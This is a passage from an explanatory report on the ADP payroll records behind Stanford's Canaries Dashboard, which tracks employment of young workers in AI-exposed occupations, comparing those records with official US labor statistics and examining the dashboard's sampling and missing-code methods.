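# The ADP payroll data behind Stanford's AI Economic Indicators

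## The platform, ADP and the official job statistics

The AI Economic Indicators are free online dashboards from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with regularly updated figures on how artificial intelligence is affecting work, productivity and growth. One of them, the Canaries Dashboard, uses payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. It tracks monthly employment in occupations whose tasks AI could largely do, such as proofreading, and in occupations where AI could do very little of the work, such as home health care. Economists and journalists now cite its figures when debating whether AI is reducing employment among young people.

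### The launch and its aims

The lab opened the platform on June 10, 2026. In its launch statement, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) argued that the standard economic statistics predate any technology that could change work task by task or give consumers benefits that price measures miss. As a result, real shifts can go unnoticed or come to light long after they happen. The lab's director, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, said, "We are flying blind into one of the most consequential periods in world history." The figures are free, and the lab wants policymakers, researchers, employers and workers to use them. The philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Siegel Family Endowment pay for the work, along with individual donors.

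On the platform's front page, *AI Economic Indicators*, the lab sets itself five questions:

- how AI affects employment and wages across occupations and groups of workers
- whether those effects are visible in broad measures such as productivity and GDP
- whether ordinary economic statistics capture the benefits to consumers
- how the skills that employers ask for are changing
- how far people use AI to complement human labor and how far to replace it

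ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, said at the launch that the payroll data would allow researchers to track wages, hiring patterns and career mobility. The dashboards do not yet cover all of these. In early December 2026, every chart on the Canaries Dashboard showed either employment or the make-up of the sample.

### Three dashboards, one of them built on ADP data

The platform started with three dashboards, which use very different data. Only the Canaries Dashboard, a joint product of the lab and ADP Research, the company's economics arm, uses ADP records. It is named after the canaries that coal miners once took underground because the birds collapsed from bad air before the miners did. The name reflects the idea that AI may affect certain workers, especially young ones in occupations exposed to it, before it affects the wider labor market.

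The lab launched the second dashboard as the Takeoff Tracker and had renamed it the Transformation Tracker by August 2026. It covers the whole economy. According to *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the lab started from the work of the economist William Nordhaus, who asked in 2021 what signs would show that automation was about to set off explosive growth. The tracker follows 12 series, including productivity growth, real interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. For each series, the lab fits a statistical model to data up to 2019 and simulates a range of later values, with the trend held flat at its 2010 level. A recent value at or above the 95th percentile of that range counts as strong evidence of transformation. Two series met that standard in May 2026, according to the lab's first research note, *AI Economic Indicators* (2026),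 but the lab saw no decisive evidence in the set as a whole.

The Adoption Monitor collects surveys of who uses AI. The November 18, 2026 version, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), reports that 62 percent of Americans surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI in their personal or working lives. Its data on firms come from senior executives in seven countries. All of these data are self-reported and none are linked to the payroll records, so readers cannot use the two dashboards together to check whether the particular employers in ADP's data have adopted AI.

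At the launch, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab promised more dashboards in the coming months, but as of December 5, 2026, it had not added another built on ADP data. The Canaries Dashboard had gained a breakdown by gender, and ADP Research began publishing a monthly post on the main results in July. The lab describes the dashboard as monthly, though in early December the page was still dated October 21. The lab has also said that future versions will use a larger sample, reweighted to correct its make-up, but it had not yet made that change.

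### ADP and why it holds the records

ADP, short for Automatic Data Processing, sells payroll and personnel services to other companies. It says it has more than 1.1 million clients in over 140 countries (ADP, 2026). In the United States, it processes payroll for more than 500,000 employers with some 26 million workers, according to the Pew Research Center.

Each pay period, ADP works out what its clients' employees have earned, subtracts taxes and other deductions, pays the employees, and sends the taxes to the authorities. ADP's *Summary of Significant Accounting Policies* (2026) describes a trust that holds most of the clients' funds until they go to employees, tax authorities and other payees. Running payroll requires ADP to know who works for each client and what each person earns, so it has a detailed record of employment at its clients that it updates continually. Errors in pay tend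 to be noticed quickly because employees who get the wrong amount complain. There is less pressure to correct some other fields, such as occupation, because a wrong label doesn't change anyone's pay.

The Pew Research Center puts the 26 million workers whose payroll ADP handles at about a fifth of the private-sector workforce. The lab's figure is one in six U.S. workers, which is lower because the total includes government employees. The Canaries Dashboard uses a much smaller part of ADP's payroll data. At launch, its sample consisted of 25,000 firms, which in November 2022 employed 4.6 million workers whose occupations the lab could identify.

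Press accounts sometimes confuse the two numbers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, a *Fortune* article about the dashboard, correctly gives the 4.6 million figure but then says the dashboard processes data on roughly one in six American workers. If 26 million people are a sixth of the workforce, 4.6 million are about 3 percent of it, which is still a very large sample by the standards of labor research. Readers who think the sample covers a sixth of the workforce are also likely to assume that it is representative, but the lab warns that it represents neither the US labor market nor ADP's full client base.

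### How Stanford and ADP came to work together

The partnership between ADP and Stanford began with the National Employment Report (NER), ADP's monthly estimate of employment in the US private sector, which ADP decided to rebuild in 2022. According to Latin Post's *New ADP National Employment Report to Launch Late Summer 2022* (2022), a reprint of ADP's release, ADP announced the collaboration in April, suspended the old report over the summer, and set August 31 as the date for the new one. Richardson presented the new method on August 30 (ADP Research, 2022).

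According to the lab's project page, *National Employment Report (ADP)*, its role was to make sure that the models and results met academic standards. The new report was to estimate job growth weekly as well as monthly, with breakdowns by industry and business size. ADP and Stanford reweight the report's payroll records to match the whole economy, which the lab does not do for the Canaries Dashboard. Figures from the two products are therefore not interchangeable, even though both use ADP's records and involve ADP and Stanford.

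Stanford's economists formed a working relationship with ADP through the rebuilt report, and in August 2025 they used ADP's records to study a question that the NER does not address. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at the lab, the labor economist Bharat Chandar and the research scientist Ruyu Chen, released the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (the Canaries paper), which traced employment by age and occupation after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The paper reported a relative fall in employment among early-career workers, aged 22 to 25, in the occupations most exposed to AI. In a notice for a joint webinar that October, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) acknowledged that much of the paper would have been impossible without ADP's data. The August 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) uses records through June 2026.

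The paper started a debate that a single snapshot could not settle. In their note on the August 2026 revision (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), the researchers write that they do not regard their study, or any other single study, as definitive, and that they do not know whether the patterns will speed up, level off or reverse. They give this uncertainty as one reason for measuring continuously, and they plan to keep the paper's key results up to date on the Canaries Dashboard.

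A second joint project uses ADP's records differently and may eventually lead to more published figures. Brynjolfsson and Richardson (2026) announced a plan to put a price on each task in a job in *AI and the great job unbundling*, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The researchers use software to match the text of job postings with the standard task descriptions in O*NET, a Labor Department database of occupations, and then estimate how much more or less employers pay when a job includes a given task.

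The first results came in July 2026 in *Unbundling jobs* (Richardson and Wang, 2026), a study with no accompanying dashboard. It covers selected jobs in information technology, and its sample of about 7,000 workers at some 600 employers was drawn from more than 5 million postings linked to more than 9 million workers. Other things equal, jobs that involved designing databases paid more and jobs that involved maintaining equipment paid less. Richardson and Wang call the study an early proof of concept, which seems right for such a narrow sample.

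### Who answers for what

Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford lab, is first of the Canaries paper's three authors, and works with ADP on the NER. He came to Stanford in 2020 after three decades at MIT, where he became known for measuring what computers contribute to productivity. Richardson is ADP's chief economist and heads ADP Research. She also works on the NER and writes most of what ADP publishes about the dashboard, but she did not co-write the paper. The dashboard largely follows the paper's method.

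The partners differ in how much they read into the results. In her launch post, *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications*, Richardson wrote that the dashboard had already shown AI's effects on software development and customer service. The lab's wording on the dashboard page is more careful, and safer to use when quoting the numbers. It describes a correlation between employment trends and an occupation's openness to AI, and explicitly does not claim that one causes the other. Chandar's slides for a July 2026 talk, *AI and Labor Market Trends* (2026), include the same warning.

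Both sides also have some commercial interest in AI. ADP advertises "AI-driven insights" to employers, and Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that measures the use of AI in businesses. These interests could influence how the data are interpreted, though it is hard to see how they would distort a count of people on a payroll.

### Terms and official statistics

Payroll records are administrative data, meaning records that an organization keeps to run something, such as a payroll or a tax system, and that researchers later reuse. In a survey, by contrast, researchers choose the questions and the people who answer them.

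An occupation code is a number that places a job in a standard list, so that a "junior Java engineer" at one firm and an "application developer II" at another both count as software developers. The lab merges some of the detailed codes in the federal list, the Standard Occupational Classification, and works with just over 730 occupations.

AI exposure is a score for how far AI could affect the tasks of an occupation. Chandar breaks it down into which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them. Mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders are among the most exposed. Each occupation has a single score, so a proofreader at a firm that has never bought an AI product gets the same score as one whose employer uses AI all day.

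An employment index is the number of people employed in a group divided by the number employed in a fixed starting month. If a group of firms had 1,000 young software developers in the starting month and has 900 now, the index has fallen from 1 to 0.9. The index lets readers compare large and small groups on one chart, but it doesn't show how large each group is.

Four government sources matter for comparison. The Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, is the source of the official unemployment rate. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey (ACS) is also a household survey, but it is much larger and its results come out once a year.

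The other two count jobs from the employer's side. The Current Employment Statistics (CES) program surveys employers each month about how many people are on their payrolls, and it produces the headline monthly jobs figure. The NER also estimates the private-sector part of that figure, so economy watchers turned to ADP in the autumn of 2025, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics was not publishing its reports.

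The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) is close to a complete count of US jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles it from the records employers must file for unemployment insurance, so it too is administrative data. Compiling such a complete count takes time, and the results appear months after the quarter they describe. In October 2025, Brynjolfsson and Richardson used the QCEW as the benchmark for testing how well ADP's records represent American employees.

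## What payroll records show that surveys and official statistics cannot

An analyst who wants to know whether and when employment of young software developers began to fall needs data that show each worker's age and occupation, include enough young developers to distinguish a real change from chance, and are collected often enough to date the start of the change. The CPS, CES, QCEW and ACS each fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

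### Too few young developers in the household survey

The Current Population Survey (CPS) records age and occupation, and its results come out a few weeks after the month they describe, but its 60,000 households include very few young software developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted between 23 and 48 developers aged 22 to 25 in each month's survey, along with 30 to 63 customer service representatives and 17 to 41 home health aides of the same age. When the researchers charted employment by age in these three occupations, the estimates often jumped by 20 percent or more from one month to the next, even though millions of Americans do these jobs.

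The sampling error can be estimated roughly by assuming that interviewers pick people independently and at random, that every respondent counts equally, and that the two months being compared have no respondents in common. Suppose the interviewers find 35 young developers in the first month. For a group this small, the number found varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number. Here that is about 6 people, or 17 percent, even if nothing in the labor market has changed.

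Comparing two months means comparing two noisy counts, n₁ and n₂. By the usual 95 percent standard, the difference stands out from chance if

(n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂) > 1.96

A drop from 35 developers to 20 just passes, since 15 divided by the square root of 55 is 2.02, but a drop to 21 gives 1.87 and fails. So employment would have to fall by about 43 percent before the analyst could be reasonably sure it had fallen at all.

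The real survey differs from these assumptions in two ways that affect its precision. Some respondents represent more people than others, which adds noise. The Census Bureau also interviews each household for four months, stops for eight, and then interviews it for four more, so consecutive months share most of their respondents and estimates of month-to-month change are somewhat less noisy. This doesn't help with a comparison between November 2022 and June 2026, which have no respondents in common.

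Averaging over a year helps less than one might expect, because the survey interviews the same people repeatedly. Twelve months with 35 developers each make 420 interviews, but with only about 120 different people. A fall between two widely separated years would still have to be about 25 percent to stand out. A 15 percent fall, which would be serious for new computer science graduates, could easily go unnoticed.

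Several research teams have used the CPS to study AI and young workers. Pooling many occupations gives analysts more respondents, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the CPS series remained volatile even when they grouped all occupations into exposure quintiles.

### Employer counts without ages or occupations

The CES sample covers more than 600,000 worksites with about a quarter of all US payroll jobs, but the survey does not collect workers' ages or occupations. According to Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks the worksites each month for their number of employees, how many are women, how many are production or nonsupervisory workers, and total payroll and hours. An analyst therefore cannot use the CES to isolate young software developers. It does report employment in computer systems design, but that industry also employs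 receptionists and 55-year-old managers, and many developers work for banks and retailers.

Fewer employers now take part in the BLS survey, though the size of the problem depends on which rate is used. The collection rate is the share of participating employers who answer in time for a given estimate. In 2024 it averaged 60.4 percent for the first monthly estimate, 89 percent for the second and 90.9 percent for the third, according to Brynjolfsson in *How representative is ADP employment data?* The response rate is the share of all selected employers who answer, counting those that refused to take part or stopped answering long ago. It fell from 61 percent in April 2015 to 42.6 percent in March 2025, according to the economist Chen Yeh in the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* (2026).

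Revisions have grown too. Decker found that the average revision to private employment between the first and third estimates, up or down, was 0.065 percent in 2020–2025, compared with 0.028 percent in 2015–2019. With some 135 million private jobs, 0.065 percent is nearly 90,000 jobs, which can be as large as a month's job growth. From 2021 to 2024, most of the revision came from updated seasonal adjustments. In 2025 it came mainly from new data, such as late answers from employers.

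Brynjolfsson found that revisions had lowered the BLS estimate for the first half of 2025 by about 488,000 jobs, while revisions to the NER nearly canceled out, for a net change of 2,000. The comparison covers only six months, and Brynjolfsson helps produce the NER.

The CES is a reasonably good survey. Once a year the BLS corrects it against data drawn mostly from the QCEW. Decker calculates that these corrections have averaged about 0.3 percent of private employment since 2004, less than half the size of the annual revisions to GDP, although the correction for March 2025 was the largest since 2009. He also points out that the CPS unemployment rate gets no such corrections only because there is no complete count to check it against. For the analyst, the bigger problem is that the CES lacks workers' ages and occupations, and would lack them even if every employer responded.

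The QCEW covers more than 95 percent of US employment, so it has little sampling error, but the BLS publishes it five or six months after the quarter ends. The count for June 2026 was not due until around December, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported on June's payrolls in August. The QCEW also breaks down employment and wages only by industry, place and size of employer, not by workers' age or occupation. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators add age to similar records, but they too classify jobs by industry rather than occupation.

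### The American Community Survey and its delays

The ACS comes closest to answering the question. It samples about 3.5 million addresses a year, so it includes far more young developers than the CPS, and it records both age and occupation. It can show whether their employment fell from one year to the next, but it is much less useful for establishing when the fall began, because each annual figure averages interviews from January to December. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. A decline that began that spring would point to a different cause than one that began the following winter, but both could appear in the ACS as a lower figure for 2023 than for 2022.

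The survey also comes out late. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised the Canaries paper in August 2026, the latest available wave was from 2024. The Census Bureau released its *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026) on October 29, but counting developers aged 22 to 25 also requires the microdata, the file of anonymized individual answers. In mid-October the Census State Data Centers (2026), a network that helps people in each state use census data, noted that the microdata still had no release date. The Census Bureau (2026) expects to publish five-year estimates in January 2027, but these combine answers from 2021 through 2025 and would hide any change within that period.

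A Commerce Department order of June 4, 2026, delayed the 2025 release. According to *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), a paper from the Association of Public Data Users, the order lets the Census Bureau protect respondents' privacy only by withholding figures or making them coarser, for example by rounding or merging groups. The association worries mainly about figures for neighborhoods and rural areas. Figures for small groups defined by age and occupation could also be affected, because people are easiest to identify in small groups.

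The Census Bureau also changed some of the questions in the 2025 survey. Its preview, republished in *Census Bureau Sets Oct. 29 Release for 2025 American Community Survey* (2026), listed the labor force among the topics with new or modified content. An analyst comparing 2024 with 2025 would have to check whether a difference came from the job market or the questionnaire.

### What payroll records add

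Researchers using payroll records don't have to persuade anyone to answer a survey, and the ADP analysis sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. This lets the lab break down about 730 occupations by age group. Some combinations contain no workers, but even for early-career workers, the regressions in the Canaries paper compare employment changes in more than 600 occupations.

With a sample of 5,000 young developers, the smallest detectable fall under the formula above would be about 4 percent instead of 43. But the formula assumes random sampling, and ADP's clients are employers that chose to buy its services. Including more of them reduces noise but does not make the sample more representative of the country.

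With monthly records, an analyst can also see whether employment began to fall before or after a particular event, and whether the decline continued. The NER includes weekly figures going back to 2010, which Brynjolfsson recommends for studying strikes and natural disasters, but monthly figures are frequent enough for studying a slow change in who gets hired.

The records also follow the same person from month to month, so researchers can observe hires and separations separately. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears in a firm's records after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from them. They total each over twelve months and divide by the group's headcount at the start of that period.

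To see why this matters, take 1,000 young developers at firms that normally hire 300 and lose 300 a year. If hiring drops to 200, employment falls to 900 without any extra departures. If hiring holds up and departures rise to 400, employment also falls to 900. In the first case the people affected are mostly graduates who never got in, and in the second they are people who had jobs. An employment total can't distinguish the two. (Developers also leave the group by turning 26, or by moving to an occupation in another exposure quintile, and the researchers track those moves separately.)

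Following individuals also makes pay easier to interpret. Suppose a company pays new graduates $80,000 and 25-year-olds with some experience $95,000. If it stops hiring graduates, average pay among its young developers rises even though nobody got a raise. ADP's records let Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate the base pay of people who stayed at the same firm from the starting pay of new hires. These pay figures exclude bonuses and stock, and the records can't show whether someone who left is unemployed, back in school or working for an employer outside the sample.

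### Job postings and online career profiles

Researchers without access to payroll data often use job postings or profiles on professional networking sites. Both are quick to collect and describe occupations in detail. The economist Claudia Macaluso, in the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026), describes a job search platform with more than 130 million applications since 2020. She can observe the applications daily, along with the locations of the job and the applicant.

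A job posting, though, shows only that an employer may want to hire. The definition of an opening also varies. Macaluso notes that the government's survey of job openings leaves out positions that can't start within 30 days, while her platform data leave out postings that attracted no applications. She also can't see what applicants do on other sites, so a person who seems to have stopped looking may have switched platforms. And a posting doesn't give the age of the person who gets the job.

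Generative AI makes job postings even harder to interpret. Because it makes advertisements easy to write, employers may post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emma Wiles and John Horton for this effect. Postings for junior developers could then hold steady while hiring falls. The distortion would probably be worst among employers that use AI heavily, which are the ones an analyst most wants to study. Payroll records are much less open to this problem because they exist only once someone is employed.

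Career profiles describe people who say they have jobs, and they cover far more employers than any one payroll company does. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, bases its employment estimates on more than 100 million US profiles, covering about two-thirds of employed people, according to Macaluso's Richmond Fed brief. But people decide when to update their own profiles, and someone who loses a job may remove it the same day or leave it listed for months. If these habits differ by age or occupation, or change as the job market worsens, a change in profiles can look like a change in employment. Age is also hard to determine from profiles, and some studies based on Revelio's data use the seniority of a role instead.

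The table compares these sources for an analyst interested in young developers.

| Source | Timing | Size | Age | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | Monthly, within weeks | About 60,000 households | Yes | Yes, but only 23 to 48 developers aged 22 to 25 |
| CES | Monthly, within weeks, then revised | More than 600,000 worksites | No | No |
| QCEW | Quarterly, five to six months late | More than 95 percent of US employment | No | No |
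| ACS | Yearly; 2025 tables released in October 2026 | About 3.5 million addresses a year | Yes | Yes |
| ADP analysis sample | Monthly; June 2026 records reported in August | 3.5 to 5 million workers | Yes | Yes, just over 730 occupations |
| Online job postings | Up to daily | Varies by platform | No | Yes |
| Online career profiles | Updated when users choose | More than 100 million at Revelio Labs | Usually inferred | Yes, from job titles |

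### Tests of private data against the official figures

The most favorable evidence on private data comes from *Private Canaries*, a paper whose title is easily confused with that of the Stanford study. Five economists presented it at a monetary policy conference in New York on March 6, 2026. The program for Chicago Booth's *2026 US Monetary Policy Forum* (2026) lists them as Yuriy Gorodnichenko of Berkeley, Anil Kashyap of Chicago, Fiona Greig of Vanguard, Michael Feroli of JP Morgan and Nela Richardson of ADP. They combined ADP's payroll data, Vanguard's data on income and hiring, and checking account transactions from the JPMorganChase Institute.

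Five economists tested whether private data would help the Federal Reserve. *Blend of private and official data would better guide the Fed* (Kitco, 2026) reports that adding private data to public data improved forecasts of the monthly change in private payrolls, of the BLS's revised figure two months later, and of job growth six months ahead. The data on income and wages also helped to predict consumer inflation. *Private canaries* (ADP Research, 2026) recounts a case study of the summer of 2025, in which the economists suggested that private data might have justified an earlier quarter-point cut in interest rates. Three of the five work for or are affiliated with companies that supplied the data, so independent tests would be useful.

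In *Private Canaries*, her discussion of the paper at the conference, Daly (2026), who heads the San Francisco Fed, showed a correlation of 0.98 between the number of jobs in the NER and in the CES. Two series that both rise for most of 15 years will correlate highly almost regardless of what happens from month to month. The two Richmond Fed briefs are more reserved. Yeh's brief compares monthly changes since January 2022, a harder test, and finds a correlation of 0.80. ADP's figure was within 25 percent of the official one in fewer than half of the months, and within 10 percent in only one month in six. In the second half of 2025, ADP showed job losses three times when the BLS showed gains. Revelio's estimates were within 25 percent even less often than ADP's.

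Yeh also found that private estimates do worst in unusual times. For April 2020, the BLS reported a loss of 19.6 million jobs and ADP only 6.1 million. A difference in definitions probably accounts for part of this. The NER relies mainly on the number of people on the payroll, paid or not, and many employers kept workers on the books without paying them during the pandemic. The BLS counts people who received pay. (The Canaries researchers require positive earnings, so a furloughed worker drops out of their count.)

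ADP estimated a loss of 32,000 jobs in September 2025, while Revelio estimated a gain of 60,000. Because of the government shutdown that autumn, for weeks there was no official figure to show which estimate was more accurate. Macaluso concludes in her Richmond Fed brief that private data complement official statistics but cannot replace them, partly because private companies use BLS data to weight and check their own estimates.

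All these tests concern total employment, and most examine the reweighted NER. They give some reason to trust ADP's records as a measure of how many people its clients employ. But they can't confirm the Canaries Dashboard's figures for young workers in exposed occupations, because no official monthly series measures that group well enough to check them.

Decker proposes that the BLS obtain the underlying records from several payroll companies, rather than their finished indexes, and combine them with its own survey. He estimates that ADP and its competitors Paychex and UKG together cover between a quarter and a third of private payrolls. His aim is a better monthly jobs total, but if the records included ages and job titles, government statisticians could also count young developers at far more employers than ADP serves.

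## From ADP's payroll records to the sample studied

Decker's proposal would work only if payroll companies agreed to share their records. ADP already shares records with the Stanford researchers, on terms that determine who can check the results and how secure the monthly updates are. The researchers narrow the data from about 26 million workers to between 3.5 and 5 million.

### Terms of access

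Brynjolfsson and colleagues use anonymized records under a data-use agreement with ADP. For privacy reasons, they see each worker's year of birth but not the exact date, so they assign birth months to match the distribution of births in the US population. If they assign December to a worker born in January, that worker joins the 22-to-25 group eleven months late. In a sample this large, such errors should mostly cancel out.

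A bigger limitation is that the employers are anonymous, so the researchers can't use job postings or earnings calls to find out which firms have adopted AI and compare them with the rest.

ADP has the right to review the paper to prevent disclosure of confidential information. The researchers don't mention ADP having any right to object to their findings on other grounds. ADP also funds the lab, as a member of its Corporate Affiliate Program and as the sponsor of a research project unrelated to the paper. The lab therefore has two reasons to stay on good terms with ADP, its data and its funding, and the data would probably be harder to replace.

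The researchers cannot release the individual records. Anyone can download the occupation-level results behind the charts from the dashboard, and the researchers provide their code on request. Outsiders can use these to redraw the charts and follow the steps of the analysis, but they can't check whether ADP put a worker in the right occupation or how the results would change under a different rule for choosing firms.

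### ADP's withdrawal of data from the Federal Reserve

ADP has cut off a research partner before, the Federal Reserve. Starting in 2018 or earlier, ADP gave the Fed anonymized data on employment and earnings, free of charge according to Fortune (2025). The data covered about 20 percent of the private workforce and arrived with a delay of about a week. Fed economists used it to build their own weekly measure of employment and to predict the official jobs figures, including later revisions. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, described the collaboration in a speech in October 2019.

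On August 28, 2025, Fed governor Christopher Waller argued for lower interest rates in a speech. He mentioned the weekly measure in a footnote, which MishTalk's blog post *Flying Blind* reproduces. He added that preliminary ADP estimates showed "continued deterioration" after the period covered by the July jobs report. ADP stopped providing the data to the Fed shortly after the speech. The Fed also lost the official jobs reports when the government shutdown began on October 1.

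David Dayen broke the story in *The American Prospect* on October 21. His sources said ADP was unhappy about Waller's disclosure, and that Powell had sent the company a letter urgently asking it to resume supplying the data. The Journal reported the next day that Powell had not yet succeeded.

ADP gave no public reason at the time. On October 27, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) wrote to ADP's chief executive, Maria Black, asking for a detailed explanation by November 7 and urging the company to make the weekly data public. The next day ADP began publishing a weekly figure, the average change in private employment over the previous four weeks. Pickert (2025) reported in *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed* that Richardson declined to elaborate on the suspension but said she had been thinking about a weekly release since she joined ADP five years earlier.

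The account Dayen's sources gave is plausible, but the Fed's use of ADP data had been public for almost six years, and Richardson said on television on October 1 that "it wasn't a secret." Waller may have caused more trouble by revealing what unpublished data showed about August, when ADP had its own monthly report to release, though this is only a guess.

Stanford is in a stronger position than the Fed was because ADP Research puts its name on the Canaries Dashboard, and ADP gets publicity from it that it never got from supplying the Fed. But seven years of cooperation didn't protect the Fed's access, and without ADP's records nobody could continue the Canaries series. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) argues that private firms have conflicting goals, so users can't rely on them for consistent long-term data. An agency that plans to base decisions on the dashboard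 for years should have another source in mind.

### The filters in the Canaries paper

Brynjolfsson and colleagues include only full-time workers under 70 with positive earnings. Because of the full-time rule, if an employer cuts a 23-year-old from 40 hours a week to 20, the count falls by one even though the person still has a job. The researchers got qualitatively similar results when they included part-time and temporary workers, so a shift to shorter hours is unlikely to explain the main pattern.

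The researchers count jobs rather than workers, because each unit is a match between a worker and a firm. Someone with full-time jobs at two firms in the sample counts twice. This is rare enough to ignore, because fewer than 0.1 percent of workers hold two such jobs in a given month.

The sample includes only firms with earnings records for their employees in every month from January 2021 through June 2026, a total of 66 months. A company that signed up with ADP in March 2021 is excluded, as is one that left in May 2026. Economists call this kind of sample a balanced panel.

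The researchers also use a balanced panel that starts in January 2018 to look for a pre-trend, meaning a difference between exposed and less-exposed occupations that began before ChatGPT's release. This panel is smaller because firms need 102 months of unbroken records to qualify. The starting date makes little difference to the central comparison. Among early-career workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth in this panel, and by about 19 points in the panel that starts in 2021.

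Finally, a worker needs an occupation code, because the researchers assign AI exposure by occupation.

Together, these filters leave between 13 and 19 percent of the 26 million workers. The researchers don't give a count for each filter, but missing codes can explain only part of the reduction. About 30 percent of workers have no recorded job title, and dropping all of them would still leave about 18 million. The requirement that firms stay for five and a half years probably removes many more.

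### The dashboard's sample

The Canaries Dashboard uses its own sample. For the launch version, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept the 25,000 firms with records for the five years ending in April 2026. These firms are about 5 percent of ADP's US payroll clients, but their 4.6 million workers with an occupation code are about 18 percent of the workers on ADP's US payrolls. Requiring years of unbroken records evidently favors larger employers, since the sampled firms averaged 184 workers with a known occupation, compared with about 52 workers per employer across all of ADP's US payroll clients.

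This sample differs from the paper's in several ways.

| | Canaries paper, main panel | Canaries Dashboard at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Present every month, January 2021 to June 2026 | Present for the five years ending April 2026 |
| Updating | New end date when the researchers revise the paper | Five-year window moves forward each month |
| Workers | Full-time, under 70, with positive earnings | All workers matched to an occupation code |
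| Missing codes | Filled in from the worker's own history where possible | No filling-in mentioned |
| Size | 3.5 to 5 million workers a month | 4.6 million workers in November 2022 |

The lab describes the dashboard sample as "all workers matched to an occupation code." This could mean that the sample includes part-time workers, or the description may just not mention filters carried over from the paper. The lab has not clarified this, so the dashboard's figures may not match the paper's exactly, even for the same month and age group.

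Because the window moves, the published index for a past month such as December 2024 can change between releases even if ADP hasn't corrected any records. When the lab moves the end of the window from April to May 2026, it also moves the start from May to June 2021. Firms that joined ADP in June 2021 now qualify, so the lab adds their workers to every month on the chart. It also removes the workers of firms that left ADP in May 2026 from every month, including November 2022, because those firms no longer qualify. Anyone tracking the gap over time can avoid this problem by comparing months within one release, and can save a dated copy of any figures they cite.

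If the lab keeps the window at five years, it will also have a problem in late 2027, when the window will begin after November 2022, the month from which the lab measures growth. The lab will then have to lengthen the window or choose another starting month. It may do so when it introduces the expanded and reweighted sample it has promised.

### Missing job titles

ADP sorts jobs into more than 7,000 standardized titles, such as "search engine optimization specialist" and "plant documentation control specialist." Its research team matches each title to an occupation code using the job description, industry, location and other information. The team can't do this for the 30 percent of workers without a title.

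An employment index compares a group with its own past size, so a constant share of missing titles would distort it little. But a change in that share can look like a change in employment. Suppose the sampled firms employ 1,000 young customer service representatives throughout, and 700 of them have a code at first. If the number with a code falls to 650, the index drops by about 7 percent even though employment hasn't changed.

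Something like this happened in September and October 2025, when the share of workers without a code jumped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reduced the spike by filling in missing codes from each worker's own records. They had not done this in the first version of the paper, in August 2025, so its charts are not strictly comparable with those in the August 2026 revision.

The researchers fill in missing occupation codes in two ways. Forward-filling gives a worker the most recent code from an earlier month, so a software developer whose code was present in August 2025 and missing in September remains a software developer. Someone hired in September without a title has no earlier code, so the researchers use back-filling, which assigns the first code that appears in a later month. The main results use both methods and exclude anyone who still has no code.

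Filling in codes this way can introduce errors. If a stock clerk becomes an inventory analyst and the new job has no title in the records, forward-filling still records the person as a stock clerk. Back-filling can assign workers their later occupation before they entered it.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the codes are missing at random. They found no notable relationship between age and the trend in missing codes, but the trend varied more between industries. That variation could distort the results because some industries employ many more people in exposed occupations than others. If codes went missing mainly in finance, for example, employment in exposed occupations would appear to fall.

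The choice of method affects the results for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations. In June 2026, their employment as a share of its November 2022 level was:

- 0.92 with no filling-in
- 0.93 with forward-filling alone
- 0.88 with both forward-filling and back-filling, the paper's main method

Employment in the least exposed occupations grew in all three cases, and older workers showed no comparable pattern with or without filling-in. The researchers conclude that filling-in does not drive their findings. Their conclusion holds for the direction of the change, but the measured decline ranges from 7 to 12 percent, and the main method gives the largest figure.

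Part of the difference follows from the arithmetic. The index for June 2026 is

index = (workers with a code in June 2026) / (workers with a code in November 2022)

The study's records end in June 2026, so back-filling can't change that month's count, but it can raise the November 2022 count, which has more than three years of later records to draw on. The index divides the June 2026 count by the November 2022 count, so back-filling can only lower it. For this group, back-filling lowers the index from 0.93 to 0.88, so it must have added roughly 6 percent to the November 2022 count (0.93 / 0.88 ≈ 1.06).

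For the last few months of the series, then, the main method probably overstates how far employment has fallen. Some of the young people hired in the spring of 2026 will get their codes later, and the researchers can then add them to the months they missed. If they do, a future revision of the paper should show a somewhat smaller decline for June 2026. It is better to quote the decline in this group's employment as 7 to 12 percent than as 12 percent alone.

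The gap between exposed and less-exposed occupations should be less sensitive to back-filling. The paper's headline figure, the kept-pace shortfall, is how far early-career employment in exposed occupations is below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in less-exposed ones. This depends on the ratio of the two indexes. If back-filling added 6 percent to the November 2022 count in both groups, both indexes would fall by the same proportion and the ratio would not change. The shortfall would be too large only if back-filling added a larger percentage to the count in exposed occupations.

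### Why the set of firms stays fixed

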